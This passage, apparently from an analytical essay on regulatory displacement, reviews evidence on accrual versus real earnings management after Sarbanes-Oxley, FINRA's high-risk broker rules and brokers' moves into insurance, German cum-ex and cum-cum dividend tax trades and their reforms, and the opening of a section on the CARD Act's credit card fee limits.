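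If c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are both 1, the manager sets a and r to 5 each, and the cost is (25 + 25)/2 = 25. If a law then raises c<sub>1</sub> to 4, the manager sets 4a = r, which gives a = 2 and r = 8, and the cost rises to (16 + 64)/2 = 40. Accrual management has fallen by 60 percent, but the displacement is complete, because reported profit is still inflated by 10. Shareholders may be worse off, because accruals mostly reverse, while real actions can permanently cost the company money.

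Suppose instead that there is no target and each extra unit of reported profit is worth 5 to the manager. The manager then uses each method until its last unit costs 5, so c<sub>1</sub>a = 5 and c<sub>2</sub>r = 5. When c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are both 1, the manager again chooses 5 of each. When c<sub>1</sub> rises to 4, a falls to 1.25 but r stays at 5, because without a target the manager doesn't have to replace the lost 3.75 in accruals.

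A manager will also give up both methods if reaching the target costs more than it is worth. If reaching it is worth 30 to the manager, the manager will try at a cost of 25 but not at 40.

| What the manager gains | Accruals, before and after | Real actions, before and after | Total inflation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target of 10, worth more than 40 | 5, then 2 | 5, then 8 | 10, then 10 |
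| A target of 10, worth 30 | 5, then 0 | 5, then 0 | 10, then 0 |
| No target, each unit worth 5 | 5, then 1.25 | 5, then 5 | 10, then 6.25 |

A manager with a smaller gap might still switch, because the cost of closing a gap of 8 rises from 16 to 25.6, which is less than 30. The same law can therefore push companies close to their targets into real earnings management and make companies further away stop managing earnings altogether. A fixed target produces displacement as long as it remains worth reaching. Without a target, displacement would need some other link between the methods, such as a shared risk of detection that made real actions safer when accruals fell.

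Amy Zang tested whether managers respond to relative costs in this way. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2013), Zang examined 6,680 cases from 1987 to 2008 in which a company had just met or beaten a target. Companies under closer accounting scrutiny relied more on real actions, while those in a weak competitive or financial position relied more on accruals. Managers can still adjust accruals after the financial year ends, when it is too late for real actions, and they used more accruals when their real actions had raised profit less than they needed.

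Zang's results support the first row of the table for companies that kept reaching their targets. They cannot show how many companies belong in the second row, because a company that gave up and missed its target would not be in the sample. The near-miss comparison by Cohen and colleagues has the same limitation.

Researchers also disagree about whether the methods are substitutes. *Is there a Trade-Off between Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management?* (Li, 2017) found that companies tended to use them together. *Earnings Management by Firms in the SEC’s Pilot Program* (Hua and Skomra, 2024) studied companies that the SEC had selected for a trial of looser rules on short selling (betting that a share price will fall). It found that their managers' choices did not depend entirely on which method had the smaller drawbacks.

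### Attempts to repeat the result

Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, re-examined the original finding using different samples, equations and definitions, and data from after 2005. Their results supported many of its conclusions, but they had mixed success in replicating it. Whether they found a fall in accrual management or a rise in real management depended on some of these choices. Companies' tendency to use less of one method when they used more of the other was also weaker after the Act. One would not expect this weakening if the Act had started a lasting switch from accruals to real actions.

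Espahbodi, Espahbodi, John and colleagues (2021) contradicted the finding more directly in *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*. Using data from 1996 to 2018, they found that both kinds of earnings management fell in the years up to 2006. Real management remained lower in the long run, but accrual management returned to its earlier level. These results suggest that the Act suppressed accrual management only temporarily and did not displace it into real management.

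Espahbodi and colleagues' result on real earnings management depends on how they defined normal behaviour. They added five controls to the usual equations: market value, the previous year's return on assets, the ratio of market value to book value, future sales, and the previous year's value of the measure. When they removed these controls, their combined measures of earnings management rose after the Act, as in earlier research. The controls are reasonable because a fast-growing software company naturally spends differently from an old one in the same industry. But they can also hide persistent manipulation. If a company cuts its research budget every year to meet a target, last year's cut helps to predict this year's, and the equation treats part of the cut as normal. The researchers acknowledge that either the older studies or their own could be wrong for this reason.

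There is some independent evidence that accrual management returned. Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal studied how companies copied poor accounting practices from others. Espahbodi and colleagues report that this copying stopped from 2003 to 2005 and reappeared from 2006 to 2008, perhaps because fear of the new law had faded. Part of the original decline in accrual management may also have been companies hiding it better. Crews and Wilson describe work by Kama and Melumad, who found that companies increasingly managed how their accruals turned into cash, which made inflated accruals harder to detect.

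Crews and Wilson cite studies of two other substitutes as evidence against displacement. After the Act, companies became less likely to relabel ordinary expenses as one-off items, and less likely to manage their earnings by selling the rights to future cash receipts. If managers had just switched to whichever practices were easiest after the Act, at least one of these might have become more common.

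### Did total earnings management fall?

Another test doesn't require measuring each method. Companies used to report far fewer small losses, and more small profits, than one would expect. Many researchers took this as a sign that managers had turned small losses into small profits. The pattern should appear whether managers used accruals or real actions, so it would remain even if they switched completely from one to the other.

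Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the gap just below zero earnings vanished soon after the Act and had not returned. This would be strong evidence of suppression if the Act were the cause, but Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, showed that the dotcom boom had distorted the timing. Many young internet companies had almost no sales but very high market values. Their losses were small relative to those values, so they filled the gap without any change in how other companies behaved. After excluding companies with sales below $2 million, they found that the gap had shrunk gradually from the 1990s, with no sharp break in 2002, and had reappeared in some later years.

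Chardonnens and colleagues suggest that changes at the New York Stock Exchange may have contributed. Before 1995, a company's listing depended heavily on making a profit. Years before the Act, in 1995 and again in 1999, the exchange relaxed this requirement, which gave managers less reason to avoid a small loss. In the model, this change in incentives would lower the value of reaching the target and reduce both methods at once.

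The gap's disappearance also does not prove that managers became honest. *Earnings management in the aftermath of the zero-earnings discontinuity disappearance* covers American companies from 2002 to 2011. Companies with small losses and companies with small profits had both inflated their results through accruals and real business decisions, so some may have manipulated their earnings and still reported a loss.

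Quarterly accounts offer a further comparison because they do not have to be audited. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings (2025)* reports that the gap just below zero persisted in quarterly results after the Act and shrank less than in annual results. This suggests that stricter auditing reduced manipulation of the annual figures. It is not evidence that managers moved the manipulation to quarterly figures, because the quarterly gap also shrank.

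The Act probably reduced accrual management for several years, and some companies that still had an earnings target within reach probably used real actions to meet it instead. The evidence does not establish that the Act increased real management across the market, and it gives little support to the view that the switch was complete. A stronger test would apply the comparisons made by Iliev and by Lobo and Zhou to production costs and research budgets. If those changed more at companies under the Act than at similar companies outside it, the case for displacement would no longer depend on trends that began before the Act.

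## Brokers pushed out of one regulator's reach and into another's

After Sarbanes-Oxley, a manager who gave up one way of inflating profits might turn to another. An American who sells investments can also respond to tighter rules by continuing to sell under a different regulator. This resembles spatial displacement, except that the boundary is legal and the seller may not have to move to a new workplace.

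### Three regulators, similar products

Brokers buy and sell investments for customers, usually for a commission. The main regulator of brokers is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body whose rules need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investment advisers manage clients' wealth and give continuing advice. The SEC regulates the larger advisory firms, and the states regulate the smaller ones. Only state insurance departments regulate people who sell insurance. The table compares the three systems as described in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025).

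| | Brokers | Investment advisers | Insurance sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | FINRA | SEC or a state | State insurance departments |
| Duty to the customer | Act in the customer's best interest | Put the client first (fiduciary duty) | Usually, recommend something suitable |
| National public record of misconduct | Yes | Yes | No |
| Firm answers for the seller's misconduct | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

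Enforcement differs too. FINRA typically examines more than half of its firms in a year. Each year, state insurance departments take action against between one in 1,000 and one in 100 sellers, depending on the state.

The three occupations overlap most in annuities, contracts in which a customer pays an insurer for later payments, often in retirement. An indexed annuity offers a guaranteed minimum plus an amount tied to a market index, and since 2010 federal law has treated most of them as insurance. A variable annuity's payout depends entirely on the underlying investments. Courts treat variable annuities as securities, so sellers generally need both insurance and securities licences. In any given year, about 42 percent of brokers held at least one registration besides FINRA's.

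Because of this overlap, a person banned by one regulator can keep working under another. FINRA barred one Florida broker in 2008, alleging that he had hidden losses by sending clients false account statements. Two years later, a federal regulator banned him from commodities trading. In July 2022 he still held five kinds of insurance licence. He had first obtained one in 1978, so he did not have to enter a new industry to keep working.

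### FINRA's proposals

FINRA can bar a broker for misconduct, but its sanctions did not take effect while the broker appealed to its internal council, and these appeals took about 14 months on average. In April 2018 it proposed to make brokers with bad records harder to hire. The proposal, set out in *High-Risk Brokers* (2018), covered anyone who in the previous five years had a criminal conviction or guilty plea, or two "specified risk events". These events included suspensions, and customer settlements and regulatory fines of at least $15,000. A firm that wanted to hire such a person would first have to consult FINRA, which could demand a full application like those firms file for mergers. FINRA estimated that the proposal would directly affect 100 to 160 people a year.

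The second proposal, in FINRA's *Protecting Investors from Misconduct* (2019), dealt with firms that already had a concentration of such brokers. Each year FINRA would compare every firm with others of similar size, using measures such as the number of disciplinary events per broker. It expected 60 to 98 firms to cross its thresholds. After a further review, it could label a firm "restricted" and make it deposit money in an account that the firm could not draw on without permission. A firm that crossed the thresholds for the first time could avoid the label and the deposit by dismissing enough brokers within 30 business days.

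An older rule had already shown how firms might use such an exemption. It required firms with many brokers from disciplined companies to record phone calls with customers, unless they reduced the number of those brokers. Of the 13 firms that FINRA notified between 2013 and 2016, nine avoided the requirement by cutting staff or giving up their FINRA membership.

FINRA also foresaw ways around the new rules. Brokers might settle complaints for just under $15,000, leaving customers with less, and firms might change only enough to stay below a threshold. A broader power to impose conditions on any firm that persistently broke the rules would have given firms no threshold to stay below. FINRA considered this but chose not to propose it at that stage.

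FINRA adopted both rules in 2021, largely as proposed. The rule on restricted firms took effect on 1 January 2022, according to FINRA's *Protecting Investors from Misconduct* web page. A FINRA director told an industry conference that firms had started dismissing brokers in preparation before the rule took effect.

### Where the targeted brokers went

To trace these brokers, Honigsberg and colleagues merged records from all three systems. FINRA's public database had career and misconduct records for about 1.1 million brokers from 2012 to 2022, and an SEC database covered about 409,000 advisers. State insurance departments provided the names of some 2.3 million licensed sellers, about 95 percent of the national total. The broker and insurance records use different identification numbers, so the researchers matched people by name and location. They found about 230,000 people who had been in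 FINRA's database during the decade and held an insurance licence in 2022.

In 2018, 4,062 brokers, about 0.6 percent of all brokers, met FINRA's definition of high-risk. The researchers compared them with colleagues who did not meet the definition but worked at the same firm, in the same county and year, and adjusted for experience, qualifications and gender. Without this comparison, a firm that was closing offices or moving into insurance could have distorted the result.

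Among brokers with insurance licences, the targeted ones had already been about 4 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to leave FINRA each year. After 2018 this gap grew by about 2 points, which is the estimated effect of the proposals. The estimate for 2019 alone was nearly 7.5 points. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2018, which supports the view that the proposals caused the change. The researchers found no increase among targeted brokers without an insurance licence.

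They then looked up the targeted brokers who had left FINRA after 2018. Of these, 98 percent were still registered to sell insurance in 2022. Almost 15 percent had found a new firm and registered with FINRA again.

Brokers were more likely to leave FINRA after serious misconduct, whether or not the new rules targeted them. Serious misconduct here means a criminal or regulatory offence, a civil judgment, or a dismissal after allegations of improper conduct. In the following year, brokers who also held an insurance licence were almost 36 percentage points more likely to leave, while brokers registered nowhere else were 1.6 to 3.3 points more likely to.

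### Misconduct after the move

Of the former brokers working in insurance, 92 percent could sell annuities, so a bad seller could still damage people's retirements. Fewer than 15 percent could sell products such as home or car insurance, where that risk is small. When the researchers looked up 100 of them online, at least 60 were selling insurance, and most of the others were hard to classify.

State licences also allowed 76 percent of them to sell variable annuities, but fewer could do so legally because the SEC requires a securities licence as well. A broker who left FINRA and obeyed the law could no longer sell some of the riskiest products but could still sell indexed annuities.

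Evidence about former brokers' later conduct is limited. Most states declined to release misconduct data, often because it was confidential or they did not track it, so Honigsberg and colleagues relied on Texas. Fewer than one in 150 insurance sellers there had any complaint on record. Former brokers drew complaints more often than sellers who were still brokers, and were more often repeat offenders. Among all Texas sellers, past misconduct raised the chance of new misconduct in a given year by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with an average chance below 0.1 percent. Once the researchers accounted for past records, former brokers were slightly less likely to offend than other sellers.

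The danger therefore comes from a minority with bad records, and it remains after they change regulators. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, also found that advisers with a history of misconduct who changed regulators were significantly more likely to offend again. But the Texas comparison does not follow the same people before and after the move, so it cannot show whether they did more harm in insurance than as brokers.

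Brokers with serious misconduct were less likely to move into insurance where the state regulator had more money or imposed heavier fines. The pay gap between the two jobs had a larger effect. The median broker earned about $13,000 a year more than the median insurance seller. When this gap grew by one standard deviation, a measure of how much states typically differ, the chance of a move fell by 2.8 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in the regulator's budget or fines lowered it by about 1 point.

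### How much was displacement?

Insurance was the nearest unblocked strategy for these brokers, and most were already using it. Of the brokers who left FINRA and appeared under another regulator within a year, about 79 percent held an insurance licence at the time, so they did not have to find a new trade. If they kept selling annuities as before, the rules ended their brokerage work and left their insurance work with one fewer supervisor. That is a loss of oversight, but it is different from brokers taking up a new form of misconduct because FINRA had blocked the old one.

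The proposals also seem to have caused fewer high-risk brokers to leave than the thousands reported in the study's abstract. Even if all 4,062 targeted brokers had held insurance licences, an increase of 7.5 percentage points would mean about 300 more departures in 2019, and the estimates for the next two years were lower. Many of the other targeted brokers who left would have done so anyway.

The 98 percent figure has a more serious problem. Honigsberg and colleagues report that none of the targeted brokers who left FINRA had left finance, but in any such group some people would normally retire, die or change career. Of all brokers who withdrew from FINRA between 2012 and 2022 and stayed out, only about 27 percent were registered with another regulator.

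The way the sample was built probably explains the difference. The main data are described as covering people still registered with at least one regulator in 2022, and the analysis puts the chance that a broker leaves FINRA at under 1 percent a year. But 456,906 people withdrew during the decade, or about 6 percent a year across the 7.5 million years of broker registrations in the data, so most departures seem to be missing. If the 98 percent comes from the same sample, it describes where targeted brokers went if they stayed in finance and leaves out anyone the rules drove out altogether. The missing departures would also exaggerate the contrast between 36 points and 1.6 to 3.3 points, because a broker with no other licence who left FINRA would usually disappear from the sample.

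Another gap in the data has the opposite effect. The insurance records list only people who held a licence in 2022, so a broker who moved to insurance in 2019 and retired in 2021 would appear to have left finance in 2019.

State regulators may have known about the disciplinary records of brokers who moved into insurance. In Financial Planning's *FINRA rules pushed sketchy brokers toward insurance registration*, the association of state insurance commissioners said that FINRA sends it and the state regulators monthly disciplinary reports, and that states have broad authority to act against licensed sellers. The association did not say how often states use that authority against former brokers.

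The study is therefore good evidence that some brokers with bad records escaped FINRA's supervision and kept selling similar products, but much weaker evidence about total harm. Measuring total harm would require comparing customers' losses across both regulatory systems, including the losses that targeted brokers would have caused had they stayed with FINRA. If the rules protected brokerage customers and the brokers who left sold no more bad annuities than before, total misconduct fell even though those brokers escaped FINRA's supervision.

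### A rule aimed at the conflict of interest

FINRA's proposals singled out brokers by their records but did not change how the industry paid them. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities, which gives even a broker with a clean record a reason to recommend a poor product. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) estimated that sales of variable annuities were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

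In April 2015 the US Department of Labor tried to address this conflict directly by proposing a fiduciary duty for people who advised customers about retirement accounts. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* describes the aim as extending the duty to all advisers selling retirement products. Brokers could not have avoided the duty by giving up their brokerage licences. The proposal was close to an incentive change, because expensive annuities remained legal but recommending one for its commission became riskier.

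The department issued its final rule in April 2016, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. As with FINRA's rules, sellers responded to the proposal before it took effect. Egan and colleagues found that sales of high-expense variable annuities fell 52 percent and sales in general became more sensitive to expenses. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, total sales of variable annuities fell only 19 percent, from $32 billion in the first quarter of 2015 to $26 billion a year later.

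These figures allow a rough check on whether cheaper variable annuities replaced some of the lost sales. If high-expense products had made up about 37 percent of the market, the 52 percent fall in their sales would account for the whole 19 percent fall in the total. Sales of cheaper variable annuities must have risen if that share was larger, and fallen if it was smaller. A rise would have been a success for the rule, which was meant to steer customers towards products that served them better.

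A shift to indexed annuities would be less welcome, and sales of variable annuities alone cannot rule it out. Honigsberg and colleagues note that the market for indexed annuities has more than tripled since 2010, to over $550 billion. The quarterly totals also have no comparison group, so other changes in the market may explain part of the fall. A fiduciary duty does little to prevent outright fraud, such as false account statements, for which removing the person may be the only remedy.

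The rule did not last long enough to show whether sellers would have found a way around it. In June 2019 the SEC adopted the best-interest standard for brokers, which lawyers commonly regard as weaker than a fiduciary duty. Most insurance sellers remained under even looser standards, so a broker could also avoid the new duty by dropping the securities licence.

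## German dividend tax trades: a narrow patch, a mechanism fix and a surviving relative

Brokers who left FINRA's reach could keep selling annuities because insurance regulators supervised similar products more lightly. Traders in German shares exploited a comparable gap, between domestic and foreign banks, to collect tax refunds they were not owed. Germany tightened its law three times. The 2007 change blocked one route, the 2012 change removed the mechanism behind the trades, and the 2016 change made a closely related trade much riskier.

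### How cum-ex trades worked

When a German company pays a dividend, about 26.4 percent of it is withheld for the tax authorities. If we round that to 25 percent, a shareholder receives 75 in cash from a dividend of 100. The shareholder's bank also issues a certificate for the other 25, which a fully taxable German investor can set against other tax or claim as a refund.

In a cum-ex trade (from the Latin for "with" and "without"), a seller sold shares with the right to a dividend and delivered them without it. The trade exploited the two days that German exchanges allowed for delivery. Suppose a share is worth 1,100 just before the dividend and 1,000 just after. In its basic form, which Laturnus, Reichel and Wahrenburg (2022) describe in *Spillovers of cum-ex and cum-cum trading with single stock futures*, the trade has three parties and runs as follows:

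1. Just before the dividend date, a short seller (someone selling a share they do not yet own) sells the share to a buyer for 1,100.
2. The company pays the dividend to the share's actual owner, who receives 75 and a certificate for 25. The tax office receives 25.
3. The short seller obtains the share from the owner for 1,000 and delivers it to the buyer. The buyer paid for a dividend that did not come with the share, so the short seller also pays 75 in compensation.
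4. The buyer's bank treats the 75 as an ordinary dividend after tax and issues a second certificate for 25.
5. The share goes back to its original owner for 1,000.

The owner and the buyer each claim a refund. The tax office has received 25 and pays out 50.

| | Short seller | Buyer | Original owner | Tax office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss on the share | +100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Dividend or compensation | −75 | +75 | +75 | 0 |
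| Tax received | 0 | 0 | 0 | +25 |
| Refunds | 0 | +25 | +25 | −50 |
| Total | +25 | 0 | 0 | −25 |

The short seller makes the whole profit. The buyer files the false claim, bears the legal risk and only breaks even, so the buyer has no reason to take part unless the short seller shares the gain. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, Buettner and colleagues concluded that buyers and sellers must have colluded, because two strangers trading on an exchange would rarely both have profited. Much of the press had instead described cum-ex traders as people who came upon a technical defect in the tax system while searching the market for profitable trades.

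Laturnus and colleagues found traces of how the short seller and buyer split the money. They examined single-stock futures, contracts that fix a price today for a company's shares at a later date. The short seller could pass part of the profit to the buyer by overpaying them for one of these contracts. Before 2012, futures on German shares were overpriced around dividend dates by an average of 13.4 percent of the dividend, about half of the tax refund. The overpricing disappeared after the 2012 reform.

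### The patch of 2007 and the fix of 2012

Before 2007, the company paid the tax and the shareholder's bank issued the certificate, so the bank was certifying a payment it had not made. From January 2007, the short seller's bank had to withhold tax on the compensation payment. In the example, the tax office would then receive 50 and refund 50. But the rule applied only to banks in Germany. A short seller with a foreign bank paid no second tax, and the buyer's bank still issued the second certificate.

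The nearest unblocked strategy was therefore to keep the same shares, dates and refund and change only the seller's bank. Cum-ex trading continued through foreign banks, and a parliamentary committee later counted 570 suspicious cases from 2009 to 2011. It is unknown how many trades the 2007 law pushed abroad, because some short sellers may have used foreign banks all along and no trading study compares the years just before and just after the change.

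Since January 2012, the domestic bank that holds the shares and pays out the dividend has had to withhold the tax and issue the certificate. A bank can now certify 25 in tax only if it has withheld 25 itself, so a second certificate requires a second payment. This was a mechanism fix because it stopped the trade from working regardless of where the seller kept an account or how many intermediaries took part.

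Buettner and colleagues tested the effect of the fix on 829 dividend payments by large German companies between 2009 and 2015. Dividends paid out of capital reserves made a good comparison group because they are free of withholding tax and so offer nothing to reclaim. Up to 2011, trading in shares with taxable dividends was 29 percent higher than expected two days before the shares lost the right to the dividend, and 38 percent higher on the last day. In trades arranged privately and settled through the exchange's system, volume on the last day was about four times the expected level. The researchers found no such excess from 2012 onwards.

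Deutsche Post provides a small natural experiment. It normally paid tax-free dividends, and Laturnus and colleagues found little trading in its futures compared with those of Allianz, SAP or Munich Re. In 2008 its dividend was taxable, and the number of outstanding futures contracts rose sharply that year only.

The losses are harder to establish. Christoph Spengel and colleagues tentatively put them at €7.2 billion for 2005 to 2011. The excess trading Buettner's team measured implies about €1.1 billion for 2009 to 2011. But their data covered only one trading system, and people hiding a fraud had good reason to trade elsewhere.

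### Cum-cum, the relative that survived

Cum-cum trades rely on a different feature of the tax system. A foreign shareholder often cannot recover all the tax on a German dividend. Suppose Germany withholds 25 from a dividend of 100 and a tax treaty lets it keep 15, so the foreign owner ends up with 85. If the owner lends the share to a German bank over the dividend date, the bank receives 75 and a tax certificate for 25. The bank can then return the share with a payment of 95 and keep 5. The owner gains 10, and the tax office loses the 15 it could have kept under the treaty.

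In a cum-cum trade, only one person claims a refund, and the tax has actually been paid. The 2012 reform ensured that each certificate matched a payment, so it did not affect cum-cum. Cum-cum had the same timing and participants as cum-ex, but it did not rely on the mechanism that the reform removed.

The surviving trade, cum-cum, may also have cost the German state more than cum-ex. *CumCum-Milliarden*, by the campaign group Finanzwende, puts the losses from cum-cum at €28.5 billion, nearly four times Spengel's estimate for cum-ex. The two figures may not cover the same years, and Finanzwende is campaigning for the state to recover the money.

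Cum-cum probably began long before the 2012 ban, so its size is not evidence that the ban created it. Laturnus and colleagues date the likely origin of both cum-ex and cum-cum to around 1990, and researchers had published evidence of cross-border dividend trading by 2001. Traders used futures in both schemes, so futures data offer a partial test of whether they switched from cum-ex to cum-cum. The table converts Laturnus and colleagues' logarithmic estimates for Germany into multiples. Each multiple is the size of the jump on the day before the dividend date relative to the jump in 2016 to 2019.

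| Measure | 2005–2011, both trades possible | 2012–2015, only cum-cum possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding futures contracts | About 12 times | About 6 times |
| Shares traded off the exchange | About 55 times | No clear difference |
| Shares traded on the exchange | About 1.25 times | No clear difference |

Futures activity halved after 2012 and fell much further after 2016. Combined activity in the two trades therefore appears to have declined at the first reform, which rules out complete displacement into cum-cum within Germany. Some displacement remains possible, because the figure for 2005 to 2011 mixes both trades and cum-cum could have grown while the total shrank. The quiet share market after 2012 does not rule this out, because a foreign owner can lend shares to a bank without selling them.

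### The 2016 holding rule

From January 2016, anyone claiming the full tax credit had to hold the shares for at least 45 days around the dividend date and bear a minimum share of the risk that their price would fall. The draft law, as described by the law firm Dechert (2015), did not count a day towards the 45 if the holder bore less than 30 percent of that risk. The final law raised that minimum to 70 percent.

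The rule works mainly because of its risk requirement. Without it, a bank could hold the shares for 45 days and use futures to cancel any change in their price. In the example, the bank earned 5 on a share worth about 1,000. The shares that Laturnus and colleagues studied had an average annual volatility of 29 percent, so a typical movement over 45 days would be about 10 percent, or 100 on this share. A bank that had to bear 70 percent of that movement would risk a swing of 70 to earn 5, and under the draft's 30 percent requirement the swing would still be 30, six times the profit.

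The rule makes short, riskless holdings useless for exploiting the tax difference between foreign and domestic holders, but leaves the difference itself in place. It doesn't name cum-cum or any particular chain of trades. This makes it close to an incentive change, although it also affects honest investors who happen to buy and sell around a dividend.

Later data suggest that the reduction lasted. *Dividendstripping in Germany, Evidence from the German Futures-Market* extends the record to 2023 and reports another significant fall in trading after a further legal change in 2018. Some unusual activity around dividend dates remains, and new variants of both trades have appeared. The study tested whether illegal trades explained the remaining activity, partly by examining the dividends that offered the highest profits, and found no significant support for this. Investors also have lawful reasons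 to trade around dividends.

### Did the trades move to other countries?

A German reform cannot protect other countries' treasuries, and banks that had learned the technique could use it wherever refunds worked similarly. Laturnus and colleagues looked for this in nine other countries by comparing futures activity just before dividend dates with each country's pre-2012 level.

After Germany's 2012 reform, activity rose in Austria, Belgium and France. Two days before the dividend date, the jump was about 16 times its earlier size in Belgium, 4 times in Austria and 3.4 times in France. After the 2016 reform, activity was above the earlier level in Belgium, France, Finland and Spain. It fell in Switzerland and Luxembourg, and showed no clear change in Italy or the Netherlands.

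This is some of the better evidence for spatial displacement in finance, because the increases followed a legal change in Germany on a known date. The mixed pattern also makes a general boom in dividend trading across Europe a less likely explanation. But the researchers analysed each country separately and did not track particular banks or traders between markets. The Austrian and Belgian estimates are based on 696 and 1,013 observations, compared with nearly 14,000 for Germany. They are also proportional increases, so they can't be used on their own to work out how much tax the other countries lost or whether the total was close to what Germany saved.

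Local reforms seem to have worked abroad too. Switzerland stopped banks from issuing certificates for compensation payments in 2008, and its activity around dividend dates declined. Austria suspended all dividend tax refunds in the second half of 2013 and introduced a new procedure in 2015. From 2016, its futures activity was well below the earlier level.

Such trading data can be suggestive but inconclusive, as in Finland. BNN Bloomberg reported that futures on the packaging company Stora Enso were the fifth most traded single-stock futures in March of one year, the month that determined who would receive its dividend. Nobody traded them in January, February or April. Valerie Laturnus told the reporters that there could be "several reasons" for such surges unrelated to avoiding tax.

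### Why the general ban did not stop the trades

Throughout this period, Section 42 of the German Fiscal Code also banned taxpayers from escaping tax by abusing legal arrangements, whatever form the abuse took. Lawyers call such a provision a standard, because officials and courts decide what it covers after people have acted, whereas a rule, such as the 45-day holding period, specifies the permitted conduct in advance.

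A standard has no wording for a trader to get around, but it can defeat the nearest unblocked strategy only if someone notices the abuse. A refund claim in a cum-ex trade came with a genuine certificate from a real bank. Shares in a company are interchangeable, and traders passed them through chains of intermediaries, so an official could not easily tell that two certificates related to one dividend. Spengel told the parliamentary inquiry that Germany made detection harder by having state authorities collect the tax while a federal authority paid refunds. In his view, this division left room for cum-ex trades even after 2012.

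Traders could also tell themselves, and their advisers could tell officials, that the trades were lawful. The 2007 reform may have helped their argument, since lawmakers had dealt with sales through German banks and left the foreign route open. Courts were slow to reject it. The Cologne Tax Court ruled against a cum-ex refund in July 2019, and the Regional Court of Bonn issued the first criminal convictions in March 2020. In July 2021, more than nine years after the 2012 reform, the Federal Court of Justice confirmed that the trades were criminal.

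Slow and uncertain enforcement weakens any ban. Suppose a trader gains 25 and, if caught, must return it and pay a fine. With a 10 percent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed 225 before the trade loses money on average. The threat of prison can change that calculation, but no cum-ex trader had faced a criminal trial when the trades were at their height.

When the courts ruled on cum-ex, they hardly needed the general ban, because the existing refund rule, properly read, had never allowed the second claim. A taxpayer can reclaim only tax that somebody has withheld, and nobody had withheld the tax that the second claimant asked for. The 2012 reform was still necessary because it made the false claim hard to produce.

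Cum-cum calls for more judgement because the tax was paid and the bank did hold the shares, so the case depends on whether the holding was genuine or only a device to obtain the credit. The German finance ministry set out its position against these trades in July 2021. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about similar arrangements. Laturnus and colleagues cite a 1994 Dutch Supreme Court decision that allowed an investor's refund and a 2006 French decision that refused one because the transaction was purely tax-motivated. The two courts applied different laws, but a bank planning such a trade could reasonably have been unsure of the outcome.

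### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) explained the choice between rules and standards mainly by their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers must decide in advance what it requires. A standard costs less to write, but people then have to predict how it will apply to them, and a court has to decide what it requires when a case arises. Rules therefore tend to be cheaper for conduct that is common and similar from case to case, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

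Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to draft and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 100 to draft and 10 to apply. For n cases, the rule costs 1,000 + n and the standard costs 100 + 10n, so the totals are equal at 100 cases. With 20 cases the standard is cheaper, at 300 against 1,020, and with 1,000 cases the rule is cheaper, at 2,000 against 10,100.

Kaplow also argued that people who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content they will learn only later. He separated the question of when a law's content is set from the question of how detailed it is. A rule can be simple or complicated, so if it fits the harm poorly, the reason may be its simplicity rather than its being a rule.

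Dividend trades were numerous and similar, so under Kaplow's account a rule suited them. All three German reforms were rules, but their results differed widely. The 2007 rule failed because it applied only when the seller's bank was in one location, whereas the 2012 rule applied to every certificate. Choosing a rule over a standard therefore does not determine whether a ban will displace misconduct. Kaplow's comparison also has to allow for people who study a rule to evade it. Each evasion forces lawmakers to draft again, so a narrow rule takes more work than it first appears to.

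The general ban and the ordinary law on false claims retain one advantage: they cover trades carried out before anyone wrote a specific rule. German authorities are still using them. German law lets the authorities withdraw a tax decision that someone obtained through fraud or seriously incorrect information. PwC's *Recovery of withholding tax credited in the course of „cum/ex“ tradings* covers a November 2023 Hamburg Tax Court ruling on the recovery of tax credited in cum-ex trades. The claimant lost and took the case to the Federal Fiscal Court.

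By August 2026, repayment demands in cum-ex cases had reached €3.57 billion, according to *Cum-Ex-Rückforderungen steigen auf 3,57 Milliarden Euro* (2026). That is about half Spengel's estimate of the loss for 2005 to 2011, although the demands may cover other years too. In July 2026 the financial regulator BaFin put the total burden of both trades on German financial institutions at around €7 billion, as Dow Jones reported in *Bafin* (2026).

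Cum-cum cases are taking longer. BaFin is examining how Dekabank, which provides investment services to Germany's savings banks, accounted for €478 million in tax refund claims connected with past cum-cum trades, according to Express' *Beben bei Sparkassen-Bank* (2026). Judging these trades depends on old records, which banks, funds and insurers could have begun destroying in January 2026. In November 2025 the German parliament voted to make them keep the records for longer.

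## Credit card fee limits: a ban without the expected substitute

After Germany reformed its dividend tax rules, trading around dividend dates rose in several other countries. In 2010, a new law restricted some of the most profitable charges at American credit card banks. These banks had an easier substitute than the dividend traders did, because they could raise their other prices. Many economists and bankers expected them to, but the most detailed study of the law's fee limits found no sign of it.

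Most of these charges were lawful and appeared in the customer's contract, although few customers read it closely. The case therefore tests whether card issuers seek profit elsewhere after a ban, and it is weaker evidence of what fraudsters do when they lose a method.

### What the CARD Act restricted

In *The Salience Theory of Consumer Financial Regulation*, Sarin (2018) describes how the typical credit card contract grew from one page in 1980 to more than 30. Card companies could raise a customer's interest rate without warning, for example after the customer applied for a mortgage. The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act (CARD Act) became law in May 2009, and its main limits on these practices took effect in February and August 2010.

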